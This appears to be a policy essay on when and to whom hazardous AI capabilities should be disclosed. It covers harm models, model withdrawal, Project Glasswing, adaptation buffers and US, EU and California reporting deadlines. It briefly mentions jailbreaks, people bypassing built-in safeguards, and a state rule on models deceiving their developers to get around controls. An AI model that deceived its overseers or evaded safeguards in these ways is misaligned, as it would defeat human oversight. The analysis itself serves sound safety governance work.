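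With a software flaw, each day the finder stays silent may be a day on which users could have protected themselves. If an AI capability has no remedy, publishing it doesn't give people a way to protect themselves. So even if attackers are certain to rediscover it, and secrecy stops helping once they do, that isn't a reason to publish.

### The harm model when no fix ever arrives

The illustrative model from the section on embargo length can make this more exact. As before, r is the daily rate at which attackers gain the capability, and the harm they then do is a per day before publication and b per day after it. If the finder waits one day beyond day T, the expected harm changes by

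a(1 − e^(−rT)) − b

With a software flaw, the calculation stops on the day the vendor finishes the fix. Here nothing stops it.

If publication doesn't lower the daily harm, b is at least as large as a, and the result is negative however long the finder has already waited. Every deadline is then too soon, whether it is 30 days, 90 days or ten years, though ten years is the least bad of the three.

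Now suppose publication does lower the harm, because people who hear of the danger take steps that more than make up for the attackers who hear of it too. The finder should publish when the two parts of the expression are equal:

1. a(1 − e^(−rT)) = b
2. e^(−rT) = 1 − b/a
3. T = −ln(1 − b/a)/r

If publication halves the daily harm, b/a is one half and T is ln 2 divided by r, which is the median time until attackers have the capability. The finder should therefore publish on the day when the chance that attackers have it reaches 50%. The table gives the date for two medians.

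| Effect of publication on daily harm | Best date if the median is 6 months | Best date if the median is 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts it by 90% | About 4 weeks | About 3.6 months |
| Cuts it by half | 6 months | 2 years |
| Cuts it by 20% | About 14 months | About 4.6 years |
| Doesn't cut it | Never | Never |

The formula does not include the time a repair takes. The disclosure date depends on how fast others catch up and how much good disclosure would do, and nobody has measured either for a hazardous AI capability. The numbers in the table are therefore only examples, but they show that a customary deadline of 90 or 30 days could be wrong by years.

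A constant rate is also a poor guess for AI. The chance that attackers have a capability might stay near zero for 14 months and then jump when somebody releases an equally capable model for download. The finder should still publish when that chance reaches b/a, but with a sudden jump this happens in month 14 whether publication would cut the harm by 20% or by 80%. A date chosen in advance would be right only by luck, so she would need to watch for the release.

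When there is no good date to publish, deciding whether to run the experiment may matter more than deciding when to publish. Ekins now advises researchers to weigh benefits and risks before they start and to ask whether they should do the work at all. He says that publishing led to more engagement with the problem, but he still asks whether it should have happened. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* argues for such early reviews of AI models trained on biological data.

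### What if the developer withdraws the model?

The argument so far applies only if nothing can be done about the model, and often something can. If a model runs only on its developer's servers and no other model is as capable, the developer can restrict it or switch it off. In one respect this is better than a patch, because no user has to install anything.

A deadline can work in that case. A finder might tell the developer that she will go to a regulator in 14 days unless it limits access. The developer can meet that date, and everyone can see whether it did. This is close to ordinary coordinated disclosure, except that the finder threatens to tell a regulator rather than to publish instructions.

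Some developers have written similar steps into their own rules. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes "tripwire capabilities", which trigger a response when a model shows them. The developer may have to tell an internal body or the government, add stricter safeguards, or stop deployment. There is no waiting period, which makes sense because the developer can begin responding the same day.

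Withdrawal has two limits. It comes too late for copies of a model that people have already downloaded. A company's filters on its own service don't cover those copies, and Campbell and colleagues note that people have bypassed the safety measures built into the models themselves. Withdrawal also works only until someone else catches up. If the median time to catch up is six months, there is an even chance that withdrawal provides less than six months of safety. That time may be well worth having, particularly if somebody uses it to build a defence.

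### Defences outside the model

Someone who wants to use a chemical weapon has to choose a method, design or select a compound, obtain its ingredients, make it, and release it. AI may help with several of these steps, but defenders can make the others harder. In the DNA-screening case, suppliers improved their checks on orders while the tools for redesigning toxins stayed freely available.

According to *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences*, specialised equipment, regulated ingredients and practical skill still limit misuse in chemistry, although AI models are beginning to overcome these barriers. Such barriers can also be weaker than they look. DNA suppliers generally check both the customer and the sequence, but a speaker at a US National Academies workshop pointed out that the guidance behind both checks is voluntary.

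The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty that bans them, considered the toxic-molecule study in OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Its expert group recommended several kinds of defence:

- keeping a list of companies that offer AI tools for planning how to make chemicals, with special attention to tools that anyone can use without an identity check;
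- drawing up warning signs for national authorities, such as unusual patterns of queries or anonymous access to sensitive functions;
- using similar AI tools to explore the chemicals related to known weapons, and to look for ways of making weapons from ingredients that the treaty doesn't control.

All of these could make an attack harder to carry out or easier to notice, but they leave the AI capability as it was. They also have no completion date. The group wants the warning signs to be a "living resource" that changes with the technology. Its recommendations came four years after the study, so a deadline of any usual length would have expired long before the defences were ready.

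This is the strongest objection to the argument, because a model's capability may have no remedy while other steps on the route to a weapon can still be defended. Secrecy can be worthwhile if it gives defenders time to strengthen one of those steps. But the people who can do that usually don't work for the developer. If the developer keeps a finding to itself for two years, screening companies and treaty inspectors can't use that time to build defenses, because they don't know about the finding.

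### Accountability without instructions

Indefinite silence is also convenient for the developer. If nobody outside knows that a model can help with a weapon, nobody can ask why the company released it or whether its safeguards are good enough. Software vendors abused such silence for years, and disclosure deadlines were introduced in response. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that openness lets outsiders see what laboratories are doing, and that a more secretive field would need another way to hold laboratories accountable.

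Outsiders don't need the dangerous details for that. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives companies credit for publishing a redacted analysis of how a disaster might happen. One company got half marks, partly for setting out what an attacker would need for a biological or chemical weapon, from planning to materials. The toxic-molecule researchers did something similar on a small scale by showing reviewers what they withheld from readers.

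Publishing only the fact that a capability exists may be safe, but some such statements reveal more than others. "Reward toxicity instead of punishing it" contains most of the idea behind the toxic-molecule study, so it would have been hard to announce the result without revealing the method. A developer that says its model can give real help with a nerve agent reveals much less about how, though it does tell attackers which model to try to jailbreak or steal. *The Singapore Consensus* describes some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as suitable for sharing, but treats methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system as potentially sensitive. On that view, a developer could publish the result of a test and keep the prompts private.

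The public may have trouble judging such a statement. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that researchers who test whether AI helps with weapons risk breaking national security laws or weapons treaties. They often test whether it helps with harmless tasks instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and much of the relevant data is classified. A developer could exaggerate a danger or play it down, and most readers would have no way to tell. An independent reviewer could examine the evidence and vouch for the statement without making that evidence public.

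### Telling a government, telling defenders and telling the public

A finder who publishes a software flaw tells everyone at once, which is reasonable if any of the product's users may need to act. With a hazardous capability, fewer people can act and they need to know different things, so there is no reason to tell them all on one date.

| Who hears | What they can do | What they need to know | A sensible time |
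|---|---|---|---|
| A government | Press for restrictions; watch sales of key ingredients | Which model it is, and the evidence | As soon as the finder is reasonably sure |
| Defenders, such as DNA suppliers and other AI developers | Improve screening and safeguards | Enough to build and test a defence | As soon as they can start work |
| The public, told only that the capability exists | Question the developer; press for rules | The danger in general terms, and what has been done about it | Once urgent restrictions are in place, or on a fixed date |
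| The public, told the method | Usually very little | Nothing they can use to protect themselves | Perhaps never, or once attackers have it anyway |

In the harm model, b is the harm after attackers have heard the news along with everyone else. If the finder can tell only defenders, she gets most of the benefit of publication without the harm from informing attackers, so she has little reason to wait, and the main risk is a leak.

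Telling defenders early also changes the best date for telling the public. Suppose publication would halve the daily harm, but only because it would lead screening companies to tighten their checks. The finder should then publish at the median time. But if she tells those companies privately on the first day and they take the same steps, the harm has already halved. Publication can no longer reduce it, so on these numbers she should never publish the method. The case for telling the public that the capability exists remains, but it depends on accountability.

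The toxic-molecule researchers followed roughly this order at first. Disarmament experts heard the talk in 2021, and Spiez Laboratory and the reviewers saw the article before anyone else. Most of the official contacts that Ekins lists came during or after the month of publication. They include contacts with the White House and the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a workshop co-organised by the OPCW, and a telephone call from the FBI. The researchers could presumably have briefed some of those officials privately months earlier.

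But a briefing would not have reached everyone the authors had in mind. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) presented the article as a "wake-up call" to people who use AI for drug discovery. So many companies and academic groups do this that telling them all is much the same as telling the public. Private warnings suit a defence that depends on a few organisations, as DNA screening largely does.

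The channels for separate warnings are still rudimentary. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends coordination centres that would sort reports by label. Meta could subscribe to reports about one of its models, and a government agency could subscribe to reports about effects on cybersecurity. *FLARE-AI* (2026) says that the existing system for disclosing software flaws lacks precedents for many cases specific to machine learning. Someone who finds a hazardous capability may therefore have to work out alone whom to tell.

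Telling a government is also risky. Some states have made chemical weapons, and a warning about a new way to make one could give them the idea. A government may also classify the finding, and then the public and defenders in other countries may never hear of it. A fixed date for a minimal public statement would limit this secrecy. The developer and the government may not have a remedy by then, but they can still meet the deadline if the statement only has to say what they have done so far.

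## What clocks are used when there is no patch to wait for?

AI developers and governments already set time limits for handling dangerous capabilities. Some delay a model's public release so that defenders can prepare. Others set a deadline for a company to inform a government. Hardly any require anyone to make the capability less dangerous before the time runs out.

### Six months for GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2's capabilities but held back the largest version of the model. It released a much smaller version and promised to discuss this strategy publicly again in six months. OpenAI wanted to give researchers time to study how people might misuse the model, and other laboratories time to think about their own releases.

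OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, nine months after the announcement. It said then that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI set the six-month date itself and committed only to talk by then. By November, nobody had made fake news or fake reviews harmless. The wait did produce some information about the danger, which is reasonable to wait for when no remedy is coming. But the information wasn't very good, because people didn't have the strongest version for most of those months. The copy that two students published before OpenAI's release gave a slightly better test of the danger.

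### Two months for Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic kept it from the public and offered it through Project Glasswing to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan. Anthropic said, according to Quartz, that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. It could write a working exploit for them on the first attempt in more than 83% of cases.

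The purpose was to give defenders a head start before attackers had a comparable model, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*.

A head start for defenders helps more with the ability to find software flaws than with most other dangerous capabilities, because defenders can use the model to look for the same flaws attackers would. Once users have installed a patch for a flaw, an attacker with an equally good model gains nothing by finding it. Nobody can patch the capability itself, but while access is restricted, defenders can use it to find many ordinary flaws that can be patched. A head start helps less with a model that can design a nerve agent, because designing the agent doesn't also produce an antidote.

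Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone's on notice* pointed out that each flaw came under the usual custom of giving the vendor about 90 days. But the restriction on the model itself apparently had no end date.

At first, the partners could not share their findings outside the programme. Anthropic said the partners themselves had asked for confidentiality because they worried about exposing sensitive findings and about becoming targets if attackers learned they were taking part. But under those terms, a bank that found a weakness could not warn another bank outside the programme. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Anthropic that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks.

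Anthropic loosened the terms in May. Partners can now say they take part and share findings, tools and code with other companies' security teams, regulators, open-source maintainers, journalists and the public. They still have to follow the normal rules of responsible disclosure.

The change fits the reason for waiting much better than the original terms did. If the wait is to give defenders time for repairs, the people who maintain the software need to hear about the flaws. But the change did not settle the complaint that a few dozen large organisations could use the model while everyone else depended on what those organisations chose to share. Quartz reports that banks with access were sharing findings with smaller banks without it, which helps, but the smaller banks still can't use the model to search their own systems.

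On 2 June Anthropic expanded the programme to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It also warned that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research. A week later it released a new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards, and Mythos 5, which has some of those safeguards lifted, went only to approved defenders.

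Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of this class, to the public with safeguards about two months after the restricted release began. Defenders had not finished their work. Anthropic's partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the company had just said that the bottleneck was now checking, disclosing and patching them. Anthropic presumably released the model because it trusted the safeguards, which outside testers had attacked for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

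On 12 June, the US government used its export-control powers to order Anthropic to suspend all access to both models, and Anthropic switched them off for all customers worldwide. Anthropic said a narrow jailbreak triggered the order by getting the model to read code and repair its flaws, which it said competing models could also do. The shutdown lasted nineteen days, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026).

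The previous section described this withdrawal as the one quick response to a dangerous model, and it did take effect quickly. It is less clear whether it protected anybody. If Anthropic was right about its competitors, attackers lost little, while approved defenders lost access to Mythos 5. *Policy Pulse* also complained that the government had published no technical threshold and no visible way to appeal. Outsiders therefore could not know what had to change before the models could come back.

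### The adaptation buffer

Before Mythos existed, Helen Toner, who writes about AI policy, proposed thinking of such periods as "adaptation buffers" (*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, 2025). An adaptation buffer is the gap between the most advanced models and the widely available ones, when people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it.

The argument starts from the observation that training the best model in the world costs more every year, while matching a level of ability that somebody has already reached gets cheaper very fast. Toner says a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

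A government can therefore watch the most advanced models by concentrating on a few companies, but to stop people from ever getting a particular ability, such as help with attacking a power grid, it has to watch more people each year. Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year, until anyone who owns enough soil is a suspect. She concludes that trying to hold back such an ability indefinitely would fail and threaten people's freedom.

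She still sees a use for restrictions, since they can allow more time to prepare other defences. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) made a similar case a year earlier. It argues that societies should try to control how far a capability spreads, but should also reduce the harm it does once it has spread to a given extent.

Toner's examples of useful work include helping power and water operators improve their security, and building defensive software with the best available models. For biology, she suggests screening DNA orders, developing vaccines that work against many viruses, and stockpiling protective equipment. She says she isn't an expert in either field and offers the list only as a sketch.

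The buffer starts when people can clearly forecast a capability, which may be before any model has it. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of models that anyone can download. Researchers can also lengthen it by learning to forecast capabilities earlier, for example by testing how much current models help people with biological tasks. Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, citing OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of giving such help.

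A finder who has announced a 90-day deadline can keep to it or extend it, but nobody sets the date when the buffer ends. It ends when somebody releases, builds or steals a good enough model, whether or not the vaccines are ready. Nobody is required to do anything on that day, and the defenders may not notice that the buffer has ended.

The buffer is therefore more useful for planning than as a deadline. Defenders can use it to estimate roughly how long a project can take and still be worth starting. In the earlier harm model, the buffer is the time before attackers suddenly become much more likely to have the capability.

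Toner thinks that using the newest model to defend against attackers who have last year's will work to some extent in some cases, but not well enough to replace other preparations. She also admits that a buffer may be too short, or the necessary changes too hard to make in time. A new technique might suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. She doesn't apply her argument about buffers to the danger that AI systems might escape human control.

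### How long does a buffer last?

In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that two leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. This is one of the few measurements of a buffer. It is sensible to treat the buffer as ending when downloadable models catch up, because their developers can't take back the copies.

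Other estimates sound longer, partly because they measure the time to a different event. Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have models like Mythos in 6 to 12 months, but those companies might keep them behind safeguards. Toner's estimate of a couple of years was the time until a capability runs on a home computer, and an attacker who can rent a few powerful machines doesn't have to wait that long.

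The British figure covers two models and one subject. A model may match another on test tasks and still do worse in a real attack, where it has to avoid detection and recover from mistakes. The past gap between restricted and downloadable models may not last, since the next downloadable model could close it. Attackers who steal a restricted model or get past its safeguards don't have to wait for a downloadable one.

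The number does not apply to biology. The confidential work on DNA screening took ten months, longer than the whole cyber gap, and there was no gap between models to use because the design tools were already public.

Defenders also get less than the full buffer. Suppose others will catch up five months after a developer discovers a capability. If the developer spends six weeks confirming the result and a government then reviews it for 30 days before anyone else hears, defenders have about 80 days left. A review period is useful only if the government uses it to prepare something, or if warning defenders would take longer without it.

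### Thirty days for the US government

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The text, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for "up to 30 days" before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". Press reports often overstate this as giving the government 30 days with a model before its release to the public.

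The framework therefore calls for a period of at most thirty days, which ends when the partners get the model. The government may help choose these partners, who are supposed to use their early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order sets no minimum time between the partners' access and public release. A developer could give the model to the government for ten days, to the partners on the eleventh, and sell it to the public on the twelfth.

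The framework applies to "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency designates based on their cyber capabilities. A model that could help with a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The order also bars using the framework to require a licence or approval for new models.

Nothing has to be repaired before the 30 days end. If officials find something alarming on day 25, the order doesn't let them extend the period or stop the release. They would have to persuade the developer or use some other power, as they did with Anthropic's models ten days after Trump signed the order.

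Political objections seem to have shortened the period to 30 days, a number the order doesn't explain. A draft in May gave the government 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Trump refused to sign that draft on 21 May, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, acknowledges that some people might disagree with the 30 days but calls a voluntary framework a workable starting point.

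These periods are familiar from software, where a vendor can write a patch in 90 days. A government with 30 days to review a model can test it and may learn which of its own systems need attention first, but it will rarely have time to secure them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the review might be too short even to identify the risks, and that there would be gaps if major developers declined to take part.

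The White House finished the framework by the beginning of August and has not published it. Neither the companies nor the government is required to release the results of a review or say that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Sam Altman of OpenAI volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers among the things the public didn't know.

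The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) relays an Axios report that the framework exempts open-source models. The evidence is thin, since Axios relied on three unnamed sources. If the report is true, the government reviews models that their developers can still restrict, but not open-source models, which end the buffer on the day they are released.

De Mooy accepts that a review before release is reasonable but objects to the secrecy. She points out that export controls have long used public thresholds, such as the strength of encryption, so a company could look up whether the rules applied to it, even though officials kept their assessment methods classified. She wants the AI review to have published thresholds and firm time limits too.

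The public isn't learning much from the government's other tests either. The small federal centre that assesses AI models has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

### A reporting system for capabilities

The most detailed plan for handling a capability like a software flaw came earlier, in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024). O'Brien and colleagues interviewed 66 experts and proposed a system modelled loosely on coordinated vulnerability disclosure. They call a capability "dual-use" if it could seriously threaten public safety or security, though some such capabilities also help defenders.

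A finder would report the capability to a coordinator, ideally inside the US government. The finder might work for the developer, for a government or independently. The coordinator would check the report and pass it to whoever could act on it. For a biological capability, that could include the health department and companies that make DNA. Working groups for each type of danger would already exist, so agencies would know whom to call.

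The developer is one of several defenders, and often not the most important one, whereas a software vendor is central. Treating the developer this way addresses the problem that the people who can strengthen a defence usually work elsewhere.

O'Brien and colleagues want defenders to have as much time as possible before news of a dangerous capability becomes public. They say defenders have this time only while malicious people either don't know the capability is available or can't get a model that has it. The DNA-screening group relied on the first condition and Project Glasswing on the second.

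They illustrate the plan with an invented case. A company discovers partway through training that its model can break into critical infrastructure and tells the coordinator. The federal cybersecurity agency confirms the result and alerts the National Security Council, while the company tightens its security. Agencies then use the model to find flaws and get them patched. A year later, a hostile country builds an equally capable model but achieves almost nothing with it.

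Project Glasswing followed much of this plan two years later, though a company ran it. In the example, the defenders had a year and finished patching. Glasswing's defenders were told to expect 6 to 12 months and soon had more flaws than they could repair. The example also involves a cyber capability, the kind for which a head start is most useful. In a second example, about a tool that anyone can use to design pathogens, governments track progress and develop countermeasures gradually.

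The proposal has no disclosure deadline. O'Brien and colleagues list the lack of reporting deadlines as a weakness of current practice, and suggest that developers should have to report within a set time. They cite as precedents American rules that give infrastructure companies 72 hours to report a cyber incident and federal agencies one hour. They don't propose a specific time limit for reporting capabilities. The limit would apply only to the developer's report to the coordinator, and neither the coordinator nor the defenders would have a deadline after that.

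It may also be hard to say when such a clock starts. A software flaw either exists or doesn't, and the finder can date her report, but a model's ability to help with a weapon may improve a little with each version. Several of the experts warned that a system built to react to sudden jumps could miss a danger that grew in small steps, and they wanted monitoring to become continuous eventually. A 72-hour rule needs a threshold that everybody recognises when a model crosses it, and many of the experts thought existing definitions were too vague for that.

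Some finders have reasons to keep quiet whatever the deadline. A researcher who gets a model to reveal nuclear secrets might break the law by having them. When O'Brien and colleagues published their proposal, employees who had signed non-disclosure agreements lacked protection. They wanted Congress to fix both problems and give the coordinator about $8 million a year, enough to handle 100 to 1,000 reports.

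The United States has since moved away from part of this plan. When O'Brien and colleagues wrote, a 2023 executive order required developers to report certain test results to the government, but Trump rescinded it in January 2025. His 2026 order creates a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI helps to find. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for flaws and the distribution of patches, so disclosure can be timed to a patch. A developer that discovered a biological capability would have no software flaw or patch to report to it.

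### Periods set by law

Several laws require developers to report within a set number of days. The table separates rules that can cover a capability nobody has used from rules that apply only after an incident.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Who is told | Covers a capability finding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, notification | A model meets the test for "systemic risk", or the developer learns that it will | Two weeks | European Commission | Only general capability |
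| EU code of practice, model report | Release of the model | By the day of release, with short delays in some cases | The EU's AI Office | Yes |
| EU code of practice, incidents | The developer learns that its model was involved in serious harm | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | No |
| California's SB 53, risk summaries | Release of a new model; for internal use, a regular schedule | By release; normally every three months for internal use | The public; the state's emergency office for internal use | Yes |
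| California's SB 53, incidents | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The emergency office, or another suitable authority if urgent | With one partial exception, no |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The developer learns of a safety incident | 72 hours | The state | Generally no |

The European two-week notice is based on how much computation is used to train a model, although it looks like the closest thing to a deadline for capability findings. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer usually knows how much computation it plans to use, so the two weeks can pass before training has ended and before anyone has tested whether the model can help with weapons. The Commission learns from the notice which models to watch. The developer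 must then keep assessing and reducing the risks, but none of these duties is due when the two weeks end.

The model report and California's risk summaries come nearer to what a finder would want. A developer that has found a hazardous capability must describe its risk assessment by the time it releases the model. Because these deadlines depend on release, a company can put off the European report by keeping a dangerous model to itself. California partly closes that gap by requiring the largest developers to send the state summaries of the risk from models they use only internally. But waiting three months for a summary could use up a large part of a buffer that may last four months.

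Deadlines for reporting incidents are much shorter, but they start only once an incident has occurred, so a model that could help make a nerve agent but hasn't yet doesn't trigger them. Under the European code, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten to report a death. These periods are similar to the EU's deadlines for reporting exploited software flaws. Short deadlines make sense in both cases because a fast report may limit an attack that is already under way.

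California's rule is a partial exception because it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, even if nobody has been hurt. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The model must still have done something, so the rule wouldn't cover a test result showing only that the model knows how to make a weapon.

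Missing one of these deadlines can bring a penalty, at least under the statutes, so in that sense they are firmer than Project Zero's. But a developer can meet them by sending a report, without having reduced the danger, and the official who receives the report has no deadline for warning a DNA supplier or a water company. From 2027, California's emergency office must publish an anonymised summary of incidents every year, which will help the public judge how often things go wrong but will come too late to warn defenders.

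Congress has not yet added a federal disclosure deadline. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, was reworking a bill called the FRONTIER Act in November. Her new version would require more reporting of safety incidents. It would also require developers to disclose when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement, so they would have to report this capability before it had harmed anyone.
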